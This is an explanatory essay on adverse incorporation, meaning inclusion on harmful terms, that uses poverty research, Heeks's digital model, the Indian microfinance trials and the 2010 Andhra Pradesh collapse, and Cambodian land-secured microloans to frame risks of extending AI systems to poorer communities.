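# Adverse incorporation risks in extending AI systems to underserved communities

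## What adverse incorporation means

Adverse incorporation is a term from poverty research for inclusion in a market, state or system on terms that keep the included group disadvantaged. Researchers use it to dispute the common view that people are poor because the economy has left them out and that the cure is to bring them in. Discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) often reflects the same view. Companies, governments and charities are extending AI systems to poorer regions and to speakers of under-resourced (or "low-resource") languages, which have little digital text or speech for training AI systems, and the usual worry is about who still lacks access. Access may well help the people who get it, but it may also leave them dependent on one supplier, put their data in other hands or weaken their bargaining position.

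### Poor people who were already in the market

The term came out of a debate about "social exclusion". French writers on social policy took up the phrase in the 1970s, the European Union adopted it, and the British government set up a Social Exclusion Unit in 1997. Development researchers then asked whether it also explained poverty in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Andries du Toit (2004), in *Forgotten by the highway*, examined this question in Ceres, a district about 160 kilometres north-east of Cape Town that grows apples, pears and peaches for export. Ceres had good land, water and a successful industry, but many of its fruit pickers were going hungry.

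One of them, Katriena Sym, had picked fruit and pruned trees for most of her 39 years, until her eyesight grew too poor for the work. Her husband had a job on a nearby farm that in theory paid 150 to 200 rand a week. The supermarket in town was cheaper but gave no credit, so the couple bought food on credit from his employer's shop on the farm, and the debt came out of his pay. In a good week he brought home 50 rand, and in some weeks nothing. It is hard to call this household excluded, because it had a job and a line of credit, and the two together kept it short of cash.

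*'Social Exclusion' Discourse and Chronic Poverty* (Du Toit, 2004), a second article from the same research, reports on 540 households in poor neighbourhoods around the town. Seasonal farm work paid 25 to 35 rand a day, then worth about €2.50 to €3.50. About 70% of respondents had lacked enough food at some point in the previous year, and more than twice as many ran short in winter as in March, at the height of the harvest.

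Du Toit attributes this to the way a well-functioning labour market operates. Fruit farmers need many skilled workers at the peak of the season and none when there is no work, so they hire by the season and leave workers to get through the idle months on their own. Workers accept this because they have few alternatives. Conquest, slavery and segregation had taken the land, so only about 11% of households had a food garden and fewer than one in 200 had a field to plant. Wages made up 80% of the average household's income. A person's outside option is what they can fall back on if they refuse or leave an arrangement, and a better one strengthens their bargaining position. In Ceres, the workers' outside option was close to nothing. Du Toit concludes that the workers' poverty results "from the ways they are included".

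The farmers were under financial pressure themselves. During the 1990s the government extended ordinary labour rights to farm workers while it opened fruit exporting to competition, and foreign supermarkets pushed prices down. Local accountants put the average farming debt at about 7 million rand for every 50 hectares. Many farmers cut their permanent staff. Of 77 Western Cape farms that du Toit and a colleague surveyed in 2000, 58% had done so in the previous three years, and more than half hired through contractors. Supermarkets passed risk to farmers, farmers passed it to contractors, and contractors passed it to pickers, who could not pass it on.

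The household survey has no comparison group of similar families outside the fruit economy, so it can't show whether wage work left people poorer than they would have been without it. Many people in the survey were also simply excluded. Nearly 39% of adults under 65 had no paid work, and respondents named employment as their household's most pressing need more than twice as often as anything else. Du Toit calls it "tempting" to argue that such households need less incorporation into the labour market, but he sees no realistic way back to living off the land. He instead asks for policies that give poor people more room to act within the economy they are in.

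Sam Hickey and du Toit generalised the argument in a 2007 paper for the Chronic Poverty Research Centre. According to a summary of the paper by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, total exclusion on any dimension is rare, and many poor people are included, but on very bad terms. Hickey and du Toit also objected that talk of exclusion rests on a moral assumption that inclusion is good in itself. A government that assumes this has little reason to keep asking questions once people are included.

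### Whether the term adds anything

Ann Nevile (2007), in *Amartya K. Sen and social exclusion*, replied that thinking about exclusion had already moved past a simple division between insiders and outsiders. Sen, an economist and philosopher, judges poverty by what people are able to do and be, not by income alone, and had written of "unfavourable inclusion" in 2000. On this approach, a picker who works all summer and goes hungry in July lacks the ability to feed her family through the year, and a researcher can trace that to land, wages, law and race without a new term. Nevile uses the Ceres farm workers as her own test case.

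Nevile has a point about priority, since Sen's phrase was in print four years before du Toit's study. Her reply is weaker against du Toit's complaint about policy. He grants that some writers use "social exclusion" broadly, but objects that the broad sense keeps slipping back into a narrow one, in which a group is shut out of some good and the remedy is to let it in. Either vocabulary can describe Katriena Sym's household accurately, but an official who reads the description is likely to act differently depending on which one it uses.

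Richard Heeks, who studies digital technology and development at the University of Manchester, wrote in *Digital inequality beyond the digital divide* (2022) that he found no clear and systematic framework for applying the idea of adverse incorporation. He credits this criticism to Kate Meagher's *Informality and the Infrastructures of Inclusion* (2021), which examines the financial and digital links that draw informal workers into market economies. In an earlier version of his argument, *From Digital Divide to Digital Justice in the Global South* (2021), Heeks suggested that this gap may be why the term had only a niche following. Without a framework, two researchers could disagree about whether a scheme was adverse and have no agreed list of things to check.

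### Heeks's model

Heeks defines adverse digital incorporation as inclusion in a digital system that lets a more advantaged group extract disproportionate value from a less advantaged one. He identified recurring ideas in the literature on adverse incorporation and matched them with digital examples. The resulting framework covers patterns (how value moves), drivers (why people join) and causes (why value moves in that direction).

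Exploitation is the central pattern, in which one group takes an unfair share of what another produces. Some workers on gig platforms in South Africa earned less than the minimum wage, and almost all earned less than a living wage. Commodification turns something that nobody used to trade into something for sale, as social media companies do with their users' photographs and opinions. Cost-shifting means placing a system's risks and harms on its weaker participants. In the Grameen "Phone Ladies" programme, poor women bought equipment on credit to sell phone calls, and they bore the loss as the market filled up and returns fell.

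Heeks uses "legibility" to mean powerful outsiders gaining knowledge of people or resources that they can use to their own advantage. For example, factory managers in China required workers to have mobile phones, answer them outside working hours and leave their messages open to inspection. Enclosure moves something held in common into private or state ownership. A project with US government funding collected details of hundreds of medicinal plants from the Shuar, an indigenous community in Ecuador, and passed them to the US National Cancer Institute, which put them in a closed database for drug companies. Writers on "data colonialism" make a similar claim about personal data in general. Both legibility and enclosure can occur without the weaker party paying anything, so a free service can involve both.

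Some people join such systems out of ignorance, like the gig workers in Africa who signed up expecting a certain income without clearly understanding the risks. Others are compelled. India's national identity database, Aadhaar, began as voluntary but gradually became compulsory because people needed it to get public services. Platforms can also press people who are joining anyway to accept bad terms, as some Kenyan farm platforms did over data. Heeks thinks a lack of alternatives, rather than ignorance or compulsion, explains many of the economic cases. Migrants in South Africa took gig work because legal requirements, discriminatory hiring or a shortage of contacts kept them out of other jobs. In such cases, exclusion leads to adverse incorporation, because people shut out of better options accept worse ones.

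For the causes, Heeks looks to four inequalities of power:

- **Design.** Some mapping projects send outsiders to collect data from low-income settlements and publish it for other people's use. Other projects have residents do the mapping and bring the results back on paper and to public meetings. The existence of the second design shows that the first was a choice.
- **Resources.** The Shuar knew the plants. The companies knew what the plants were worth, and had the money and machinery to turn them into drugs.
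- **Institutions.** Small East African firms that sell into global supply chains must meet standards that the lead firms set, and the lead firms use digital information to drop suppliers who fall short.
- **Relations.** A delivery platform can replace any one driver easily, while a driver who has borrowed to buy a motorbike may depend on the platform entirely. Few drivers have a union to even this out.

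Heeks points out that people who are adversely incorporated into a system often still gain something from it. He also applies the label to a group's position within a system rather than to the system as a whole. Most middle-class Indians, for example, lose little from Aadhaar, because they rely less on public services and have the connections to get round its problems. People on the lowest incomes rely more on those services and lack such connections.

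The word "disproportionate" is the weak point in Heeks's model. In 2021 he wrote that the stronger group denies the weaker one the value that "should" accrue to it, and in 2022 he changed "should" to "could". Applying the model requires a theory of fair shares under the first wording, or an estimate of what the weaker group would have received under another arrangement under the second. The model contains neither. Heeks also chose his examples to illustrate the categories, so the model is a good list of things to look for but doesn't show how often they occur. He says the next step is to apply it to new cases.

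American scholars use a closely related term, predatory inclusion. Seamster and Charron-Chénier (2017), in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt*, use it for access on exploitative terms that limit or eliminate the long-term benefits, and they count it among the mechanisms that perpetuate racial inequality. Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's book *Race for Profit* traces it in housing. Around 1968, federal programmes opened the ordinary mortgage market to Black Americans it had long shut out, and the government insured the mortgage banks against loss, according to *Redlining, Predatory Inclusion, and Housing Segregation*, an essay from the African American Intellectual History Society. Insured lenders had little reason to care whether buyers could keep their houses. According to *How Federal Housing Programs Failed Black America*, The Nation's review of the book, the scheme manipulated tens of thousands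 of people, who ended up less financially secure. Predatory inclusion is a narrower term than adverse incorporation, since it applies to groups with a history of exclusion.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that inclusion did harm can mean that the people included are worse off than if the system had left them out, that they are better off but get only a small share of the gains, or that they were better off at first but became worse off once their alternatives disappeared. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true where the others are false.

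To show that a system has left people worse off, a researcher needs to know how similar people fared without it. The strongest method is a randomised trial, which assigns access by lottery so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to access.

A trial doesn't show who got most of the gain, so a researcher also needs both sides' financial accounts. Suppose a tool adds 30 to a trader's monthly income and its owner charges 25. She keeps 5, which looks like a poor deal. If the owner spends 24 on serving her, the price could fall by only 1 before the tool was no longer worth supplying. If the owner spends 3, the price could fall a long way. Her share depends on her outside option as well as on what the tool is worth, and outside options can change. This is the reply to people who see no grounds for complaint in either case because the deal is voluntary and leaves both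 sides better off.

When alternatives disappear, people can end up worse off than they were before a tool arrived and still keep using it. In an invented example, a trader earns 100 a month without a tool and 130 with it. The tool costs 5, so she nets 125. Then the wholesaler who used to take orders by phone shuts down, and buyers stop visiting stalls that don't use the tool. Without it she would now earn only 80. The tool's owner raises the price to 40, so she nets 90. That is less than she earned before the tool arrived, but she stays because she would earn even less without it.

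| | Earnings with the tool | Price | What she keeps | What she would earn without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 130 | 5 | 125 | 100 |
| After the alternatives close | 130 | 40 | 90 | 80 |

She is now 10 worse off than before the tool arrived, although the tool works as well as ever. At the start she would have refused a price of 40, because it would have left her with 90 when she could earn 100 on her own. The most she would pay has risen from 30 to 50, entirely because her outside option has worsened.

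A randomised trial among the town's traders would miss this loss. In the early period, it would show traders with the tool earning 25 more than traders without it, and after the closures, 10 more. Both results would be correct, but they would not show that every trader had become poorer, because the traders without the tool work in the same changed market and now earn 80. To see the loss, a researcher would have to compare the town with towns the tool never reached, or have records from before it arrived.

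Whether the tool harms her then depends largely on why the alternatives closed. If the tool took their customers, it caused the fall from 100 to 80. If they would have closed anyway, 80 is the right baseline, and even at a price of 40 the tool leaves her 10 better off. Competition also matters, because if a rival offered an equally good tool at 10, she could switch and net 120. The price of 40 would then not last, even though she would still earn only 80 without any tool. The rival protects her less if her customer records and reputation are locked inside the first tool.

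### Five questions for any case

The same five questions can be put to a loan, a language dataset or a chatbot:

1. Is the person better off than if left out?
2. Who takes most of the gain?
3. What does leaving cost?
4. Who can change the terms?
5. Who bears the cost of failure?

"Left out" can mean two things in the trader's case. She can compare herself with a neighbour who goes without the tool (80) or with a town the tool never reached (100). Trials usually make the first comparison, and it is easy to report their results as if they settled the second.

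Some of the gain may go to people who never deal directly with the poorer party. In Ceres, the farmer seemed the obvious one to gain, but overseas buyers were squeezing him too. With digital systems, the gain can also take the form of data, which may be worth little to the person who gives it up but a good deal to whoever holds data from a million people.

The cost of leaving includes the income a person would lose, the debts they would still owe and the records they could not take with them. It can rise unnoticed, because people who are content with a service have no reason to try leaving. A low figure is not always a good sign. The trader's fell from 25 to 10 only because staying had become so much worse. The figure can be interpreted only alongside the price and the state of the alternatives.

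The terms include prices, rules and the use of data, and Heeks's inequalities of design and institutions show up in who can change them. Users may have some say through a regulator, a court, a cooperative or a credible threat to switch providers. Without any of these, good terms last only as long as the provider wants them to, and even a generous provider may run out of money or be sold.

Failure is easy to overlook while a system works. When a loan goes bad or automated advice is wrong, somebody loses money, a harvest or their health, and the contract often determines in advance who that will be. In the federal housing programmes, the terms favoured the mortgage banks.

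Lending has the longest record on all five. Microfinance provides small loans and related services to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. From early on, its promoters presented it as a way to bring the poor into the financial system. Digital credit consists of small, short-term loans that a lender approves automatically and delivers by mobile phone, often using phone data to score the borrower.

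## Microfinance in India: the trials and the 2010 collapse

A bank that lends small sums to poor households can't easily tell in advance who is reliable, and the borrowers own little that it could seize if they don't repay. Group lending, which the Grameen Bank pioneered in Bangladesh, addresses both problems by relying on what neighbours know about each other. Women form their own groups, every member is liable for the others' loans, and they can borrow again only if everyone repays. A woman known to be unreliable with money will struggle to find a group, and one who considers defaulting has to face the neighbours who would owe her share.

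Spandana, a for-profit lender that started in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 1998, copied the model. *The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) describes its standard loan. Women borrowed in groups of six to ten. Each woman's first loan was 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, which she repaid with interest over 50 weeks at roughly 224 rupees a week. Spandana quoted an interest rate of 12% but charged it on the full 10,000 rupees for the whole period, although a borrower owed only about half that on average, so the true annual rate was 24%. Later loans could reach 20,000 rupees. Borrowers did not need a business and could spend the money as they liked.

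Supporters expected microcredit to improve borrowers' lives as well as make borrowing more convenient. *Microcredit*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, includes a diagram in which a loan leads to investment in a business, then to more trade, higher household income, more saving and spending, and finally better lives. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. By one campaign's count, the number of very poor families with a microloan rose from 7.6 million in 1997 to 137.5 million in 2010.

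Early studies seemed to support this, because borrowers were healthier and wealthier than people who did not borrow. But people who choose to borrow may already differ from those who don't. Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues (2026) call this the fundamental flaw in the early research in *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit*, a review for CGAP, a financial-inclusion group at the World Bank. A woman who is good at business, for example, is more likely to want a loan and more likely to do well even without one.

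### Fast growth and a sudden stop

Spandana had 520 borrowers in its first year and 1.2 million by March 2008. In August 2010 its rival SKS Microfinance, also from Andhra Pradesh, raised $350 million by selling shares to the public, and investors applied for 13 times as many shares as it offered. Yunus had already attacked making profits for shareholders from such loans, after a Mexican lender sold shares to the public.

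Banerjee and colleagues surveyed poor neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, the state capital. In 2005 almost nobody there had a microloan. By early 2010 about a third of households did, and some had several. The survey figures imply that in neighbourhoods Spandana had entered late, about one microfinance borrower in seven owed money to both Spandana and a competitor. The share with overlapping loans must have been higher, since this leaves out anyone who borrowed from two competitors but not from Spandana. India had no credit registry for microloans, so lenders had no central record of what a customer already owed.

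Microloans were still a small part of what these households owed. Their average total debt rose by 48% in about two years, to 88,600 rupees, while their monthly spending rose by 38%. About 5,500 rupees of that debt came from microfinance lenders, and about 32,400 rupees came from informal lenders such as moneylenders, relatives and shopkeepers.

Nielsen and colleagues attribute the crisis that followed mainly to lenders' conduct. They say aggressive growth targets, commission pay for loan officers and coercive collection can make even a well-designed loan harmful. An officer who earns more by lending more has little reason to turn a customer away. Joint liability also lets the officer press other group members for payment when a borrower falls behind. Stories of coercion were common in Andhra Pradesh, where thousands of loan officers, mostly men, travelled alone to villages to collect from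 borrowers who were mostly women.

In 2010 Indian newspapers reported a series of farmer suicides in Andhra Pradesh and linked them to microfinance debt. The link is doubtful. *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2018) cites analyses of the families' finances that do not point to microfinance as the main cause, and notes that Indian politicians have long used farmer suicides for political purposes. But the reports came out in the same months as the SKS share sale, and a state official, Reddy Subrahmanyam, accused the lenders of making "hyperprofits off the poor".

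On 15 October 2010 the state government issued an emergency ordinance without warning, accusing microfinance lenders of charging extortionate interest, collecting by coercion and exploiting "self-help groups", the women's savings and loan groups that the government sponsored. Lenders had to stop lending and collecting in each district until they had registered with the authorities there. They had to collect in public places and could no longer lend to members of self-help groups. Nearly every microfinance borrower in the state stopped repaying.

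The ordinance may not have been intended mainly as consumer protection. It capped interest at 100% a year, when microfinance lenders were charging about 30%, and it did not restrict moneylenders. Breza and Kinnan report a consensus in many policy and academic circles that the main motives were politics and the wish to shield the government's own lending programme. The complaints about debt collection may still have been fair. Borrowers gained briefly because they no longer had to repay, but they lost a source of credit that many of them had been using every year.

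### What the trials found

By then researchers had begun testing microcredit in randomised trials. The results of six, in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco, were published together in January 2015. In most of them, the researchers chose at random which neighbourhoods or villages a lender would enter. In Bosnia and Mongolia they instead randomised among people who had already shown an interest in borrowing. Some programmes lent only to women and others to men as well, and annual interest rates ranged from 15% in Morocco to 110% in Mexico.

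Innovations for Poverty Action's *Where Credit is Due* reports that between 13% and 31% of eligible borrowers took the loans in Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Morocco, well below what the lenders had expected. *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, 2015), which introduces the trials, describes the effects as "modestly positive, but not transformative". None of the six teams found a significant rise in household income.

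The average effects hide differences between countries. The Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty* (2015) compares the results of the six randomised trials (RCTs). Its best estimate is that business profits in Bosnia rose by more than $700 a year, adjusted for local prices, but Bosnian households also spent about $700 a year less on themselves. In Mongolia, profits did not change, while household spending rose by about $600. Many of the estimates are so imprecise that they are equally consistent with a moderate gain or a moderate loss. Women in Mexico gained more say in household decisions, and food security worsened in Ethiopia.

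The same article offers a defence of microcredit that doesn't depend on income. If development means having more choices, then a loan that people are free to refuse is a gain, and more people could borrow in all six trials. This argument is reasonable for a first loan, but weaker for someone who takes out a second loan to repay the first, and weaker still for a woman whose husband spends the money while she remains liable.

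The Hyderabad trial tested standard group lending in the state where the crisis later broke out. Spandana listed neighbourhoods it was willing to either enter or stay out of. The researchers dropped those with many migrant workers, paired the remaining 104 by similar spending and debt, and randomly picked one from each pair. Spandana opened in the 52 chosen neighbourhoods during 2006 and 2007. About 15 to 18 months after it opened, the researchers surveyed 6,863 households across all 104 neighbourhoods.

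Spandana had expected 80% of eligible households to become customers, but only 18% did. Competitors meanwhile moved into both sets of neighbourhoods. As a result, 26.7% of households in the chosen neighbourhoods had a microloan from some lender, against 18.3% in the others. So only about eight households in every hundred borrowed because of the lottery, and their lives would have had to change a lot before the average for all hundred changed noticeably.

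Some of the new loans replaced old ones. The share of households with informal debts, such as those to moneylenders, relatives or shops, fell by about five percentage points, and total borrowing did not rise significantly. Households with easier access to microloans worked longer hours, bought more durable goods and spent less on what they called "temptation goods", but their overall spending did not rise. The researchers found no change in health, education or women's power within the household.

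Households in the chosen neighbourhoods were no more likely to own a business than households elsewhere. Among businesses that existed before Spandana came, average monthly profit was about 2,100 rupees higher in the chosen neighbourhoods, roughly double the figure elsewhere, but all of that difference came from very large gains among the most profitable businesses. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, profits were the same in both groups of neighbourhoods. The typical new business in the chosen neighbourhoods was less profitable than the typical new business elsewhere, and less likely to employ anybody.

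Two years later Spandana had been allowed into the remaining neighbourhoods, and about a third of households in both groups had a microloan, though the early group had been borrowing for longer. The early group's businesses owned more assets, and profits were higher for roughly the top 15% of them, but household spending was still no different. Hyderabad was also booming, with average spending in the comparison neighbourhoods rising by more than a third over those two years, which made any effect of the loans harder to detect.

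In 2019, the economist Rachel Meager published a study pooling the data from seven trials. According to Nielsen and colleagues, she concluded that average effects were "unlikely to be transformative and may be negligible". In a 2022 follow-up, she looked at the whole range of outcomes and found that most borrowers saw no effect on profits. The gains were at the top of the range, particularly among people who had already run a business. The Hyderabad result was therefore not unique to that city.

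This matters for adverse incorporation because group lending offers nearly the same loan to everyone. An experienced shopkeeper and a mother borrowing to cover the cost of an illness pay the same interest on the same weekly schedule, and each is liable for the other's repayments. The shopkeeper may double her profits, while the mother has no new income with which to repay her debt.

### When other states lost their credit

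The Hyderabad trial has the same limitation as the imagined trial of traders in the previous section. If loans raise wages across a whole region, they raise them for both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. Researchers need to compare whole labour markets that differ in how much credit they have. The collapse in Andhra Pradesh happened to create such differences. Cynthia Kinnan, one of the economists behind the Hyderabad trial, and Emily Breza found a way to use them.

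Microfinance companies that had put much of their money into Andhra Pradesh lost heavily when borrowers there stopped repaying. Indian banks, which supplied most of the industry's funds, largely refused to issue new loans to microfinance companies anywhere. The companies with heavy losses therefore had to cut lending in other states too, even though their customers there were still repaying. Most microloans last about a year, so the cut affected borrowers gradually, as they repaid their old loans and could not get new ones. Across India, the total amount on loan fell by about a fifth, or more than $1 billion.

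Breza and Kinnan then measured how exposed each district outside Andhra Pradesh was to the collapse. Suppose two lenders each supply half the microcredit in a district. One has no loans in Andhra Pradesh, and the other has 40% of its loans there. The district's exposure is the average, 20%. They calculated this from the records of 25 lenders and found some exposure in about 37% of districts.

The last step was to compare districts that had received similar amounts of microcredit before the crisis, some from exposed lenders and some from other lenders. Household surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 provided data on wages, earnings and spending. Before the crisis, the two groups of districts followed similar trends. If they diverged afterwards, the most likely reason was that the districts with exposed lenders had lost credit because of defaults elsewhere.

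By 2012, households in exposed districts owed about half as much in microloans as they otherwise would have. Other microfinance lenders, banks and self-help groups did not fill the gap. Opening a branch in a new village takes time and money, and borrowers with a good record at one company had to start again with a small loan at the next.

Breza and Kinnan first circulated a draft in 2018 and summarised it that July on the website Ideas for India, putting the fall in rural wages at 5% to 9%. Their revised paper, from January 2021, gives a smaller fall in the daily wage for casual work of 6.4 rupees, about 4% of the 153 rupees that workers earned in unexposed districts. Casual workers also got fewer days of paid work. Together these cut the average household's weekly earnings from labour by 86 rupees, or roughly a tenth.

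This seems to have happened because builders and shopkeepers lost the business of borrowers who had been spending their loans on house repairs and other local goods, and because other borrowers had been using the money to run businesses that hired people. Wages fell by about 5% outside farming and 4% in farming. One would expect a larger fall outside farming if local spending had dried up, since a farmer can sell grain elsewhere but a builder needs local customers, but the gap is too small to rule out chance. More households in exposed districts ran a business after the crisis, yet fewer of them employed anybody. Breza and Kinnan suspect that people were working for themselves because they could not find paid work.

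For every 13 percentage points of extra exposure, households had about 626 rupees less in microloans and spent about 151 rupees less a month, or 1,812 a year. That is 2.9 rupees of lost annual spending for each rupee of lost credit. This ratio is rough because it combines two surveys, only one of which has data from before the crisis.

According to the 2018 summary, the poorest fifth of households suffered most from the fall in wages, because they relied most on casual labour. But households of middling wealth, which were often best placed to invest a microloan in a business, cut their spending most. In the revised paper, Breza and Kinnan found no significant change in the share of households below the poverty line, which also suggests that the deepest spending cuts came from somewhat better-off households.

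Two results support the finding. Lenders with no business in Andhra Pradesh did not cut back in the exposed districts, so a local slump is unlikely to explain the fall in credit. Wages and spending also did not fall in urban areas close to state capitals, where people have other ways to borrow. However, the 25 lenders made up only about 18% of the market, and several of the largest lenders refused to share their records. Exposed districts also tended to be closer to Andhra Pradesh. When Breza and Kinnan left out the districts on its border, household earnings still fell clearly. The estimated fall in wages was only a little smaller, but it was no longer statistically significant.

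These findings can be read in favour of microfinance. Withdrawing credit hurt labourers who may never have borrowed, which suggests that its availability had been helping them. On this view, trials that study only borrowers would undercount the benefit, and the damage in 2010 came from a government that shut down an industry to protect its own programme. Regulators who worry about adverse inclusion should take this seriously, because a badly designed rescue can harm poor people more than the practice it was meant to stop.

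The collapse can also be read as a case of dependence. Villages in other states had come to rely on credit that could dry up because of a dispute they had no part in, even though their residents had repaid on time. As in the orchards of Ceres, the loss was passed down a chain until it reached people who could not pass it on. It went from the lenders in Andhra Pradesh to borrowers in other states, and then to the labourers those borrowers could no longer afford to hire.

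The two readings are compatible, and the data can't show how much weight each deserves. Every district in the comparison had microcredit to begin with, so Breza and Kinnan can show how much a district lost when its credit was cut, but not whether it ended up poorer than a district that microfinance had never reached. Wages might have fallen only to where they would have been without microfinance, or they might have fallen further because people had planned around the next loan and given up other ways of getting by. Breza and Kinnan accept that removing credit may not simply reverse the effect of adding it, although their model of a rural economy can reproduce the fall in wages without assuming any such difference.

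### Slow gains, slow harms

Nielsen and colleagues, who drew on 405 studies of credit for their June 2026 review, call it a "high-variance" tool. The same loan can speed up a capable trader's growth, leave a second household where it was and push a third into a spiral of debt. They trace the differences to five factors:

- who borrows
- how the lender designs and delivers the loan
- what the money pays for
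- where the lending takes place
- the period over which one measures the results

Researchers usually follow up on microcredit trials after 18 months to three years, which is often too soon to see the effects. In Hyderabad, households that already had a business looked much like everyone else at first. Six years on, those in neighbourhoods that got microcredit early had businesses with 35% more assets and twice the revenue of those in the comparison group. By then the ordinance had stopped lending in the state, so the gain did not depend on a continuing supply of loans.

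Harm can also build slowly. Nielsen and colleagues cite research from rural India on households that borrowed to cope with illness. A year later, these households had significantly more debt and were five times as likely to have taken on further loans. Illness also reduces income, so they might have fallen into debt whichever lender they used. But a single survey would have correctly recorded the first loan as emergency help and missed the later loans.

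Trials are also limited because researchers can randomly assign access to loans only while a lender is expanding into new places. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the early years, before markets become crowded and people start to hold several loans at once. The last Hyderabad survey in the main trial ended in June 2010, four months before the ordinance.

The five factors are broad enough to fit almost any result after the fact, and the review acknowledges that no published study compares their strength across settings. Its advice on regulation relies more on case studies and practitioners' views than on trials. The review is more useful where it identifies a loan term that a lender could change. In one Indian study, borrowers with a grace period or a flexible repayment schedule made investments that were more profitable but took longer to pay off, and they defaulted no more often.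 Weekly instalments that start at once are easy for the lender to collect, but they push borrowers towards investments that pay back within days.

Control of the money matters too. Women in rural India who controlled their own loans gained assets and income, while women who could not control theirs gained little or ended up worse off. A lender that measures inclusion by its number of female customers will count both groups as included.

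Lending in India began to recover in 2012 and 2013, after the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, became the sole regulator of for-profit microfinance. This removed the banks' main fear, that other states would copy Andhra Pradesh. By 2017 about 40 million Indian households held 63 million microloans from some 223 institutions, or about 1.6 loans per household, so overlapping loans had continued after the crisis. Nielsen and colleagues report that households in rural Tamil Nadu, south of Andhra Pradesh, spend around 30% of their income on servicing debts of all kinds. Women increasingly manage those debts, and their reputations suffer if the family defaults, even when someone else spent the money.

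### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** On average a little, if at all. People with an established business often gained, and some of them gained a great deal. Most borrowers saw no rise in profits. Labourers who did not borrow probably gained from higher wages while the credit lasted.

2. **Who takes most of the gain?** Nobody has set the lenders' profits beside the borrowers' gains, so this remains open. Spandana charged 24%, less than many microfinance lenders, and put its profits back into the company during the trial. The price that investors paid for SKS shares suggests that they expected a good deal more. Among borrowers, most of the gain went to the few whose businesses were already doing best.

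3. **What does leaving cost?** For one household in Hyderabad it cost little, since about two-thirds of eligible households did without a microloan and most could borrow informally. For a whole rural district it cost a lot. When half the microcredit went, nothing replaced it.

4. **Who can change the terms?** Before 2010 the lenders could, along with the banks that funded them. Then the state government did so overnight, and since 2012 the Reserve Bank has had the authority. Borrowers had no formal say. The one time they changed the terms themselves was by refusing to repay all at once, and they did that under cover of the ordinance.

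5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** In ordinary times the other women in the group do, because they must cover a missed payment. In 2010 the lenders lost the money they had out in Andhra Pradesh, and borrowers and labourers in other states paid for it with lost credit and lower wages. Spandana took no collateral, so a borrower could not lose her home to it directly. Lenders in Cambodia have often secured their loans on land.

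## Microfinance in Cambodia: debt secured on land

Microfinance in Cambodia began much as it did in India, with small loans to groups of people who had no collateral. The Khmer Rouge had destroyed the banking system in the 1970s, and charities with foreign money started the first microlenders in the early 1990s. Most later became companies, which could take deposits and lend far more. Public development funders bought shares in them, then sold nearly all of those shares to commercial investors. Six of the country's ten largest lenders began as charities.

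The average microloan in Cambodia was $409 in 2006, about 67% of economic output per head, according to *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025). In 2023 it was $4,578, or 188%, though that figure may include some loans to bigger businesses. The report is by the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which investigates complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. IFC has financed Cambodian lenders since the late 1990s.

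A borrower who repays a $4,578 loan over three years at 18% a year, the legal maximum since 2017, pays about $165 a month. Borrowers who complained to CAO earned between $17 and $70 a month from farming, and their relatives in garment factories earned up to $200.

Land made loans of this size possible. Many borrowers own land, and they usually prove it with a "soft title", a certificate of possession that local officials issue. Lenders accept the certificate as security and keep it until the borrower has repaid. Loans secured on land can be larger and cheaper than loans without it, which many borrowers wanted. Lenders also wanted bigger loans, and only three of the six that CAO examined judged their loan officers on anything besides sales and collections.

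Lending against land also removed the check that neighbours' joint liability had provided. A lender that holds a valuable title has less reason to ask what the borrower earns. CAO found that the six lenders commonly counted the income of everyone in a household but left out the debts of anyone who had not signed for the loan. The lenders also relied on credit records that omit loans from moneylenders.

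By one estimate, half the loans issued in 2017 refinanced an earlier loan. Between 2015 and 2020 the number of borrowers grew by 14%, while their loans grew by 158%.

The 18% interest rate cap, meant to protect borrowers, may have pushed loan sizes up further. A $300 loan costs a lender nearly as much to arrange as a $3,000 one, so the cap made small loans hard to offer at a profit. The share of borrowers with loans of $500 or less fell from 44% in 2016 to 17% in 2019. IFC lists the cap among several causes of larger loans, along with rising land prices and competition between lenders.

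### From a missed payment to a land sale

Human Rights Watch's *Debt Traps* (2025) describes Vannak and Sreyleak, Indigenous farmers in the north-eastern province of Ratanakiri. They soon repaid small loans they took out in 2016 and 2019, and lenders then offered them larger ones. In 2023 they pledged a land title and borrowed about $2,500 from Amret, a lender part-owned by IFC, to invest in their farm. Their crops began to fail soon after.

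When the couple were several days late with a payment, Amret's officers came to the house and told them to sell land and other belongings. On several visits they pressed Sreyleak to put her thumbprint on a promise to pay the next day. The promises were in Khmer, the national language, which she cannot read. The officers said they would report her to local officials if she did not pay.

A borrower in this position often turns to a moneylender, sometimes on a loan officer's advice. Moneylenders in Cambodia typically charge 5% to 10% a month. Someone who borrows $165 at 10% to cover one instalment owes about $180 a month later, just as the next $165 falls due. The other common option is to pay off the original loan with a larger one from the original lender or a competitor, which leaves a bigger debt secured on the same field.

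Then the household cuts its spending. Of the 18 borrowers whose complaint CAO investigated, six said they had reduced the amount or quality of their food. Ten had taken children aged 13 to 17 out of school, and all of those children went to work, some on sugar cane plantations and building sites. Five of them never returned to school. In seven households, someone migrated to find work.

The borrower's last step is to sell the land. Under Cambodian law only a court can enforce a lender's claim on pledged land, and lenders very rarely go to court over a microloan. But many borrowers CAO interviewed believed that a lender could take their land if they were a day late, and would auction it at a low price. Because the lender held the title, it seemed safer to them to find a buyer themselves. Fifteen of the 18 sold land to repay debts, and no court ordered any of the sales. One farmer sold 12 hectares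 to clear $20,625 of debt and took up construction work alongside his 13-year-old child.

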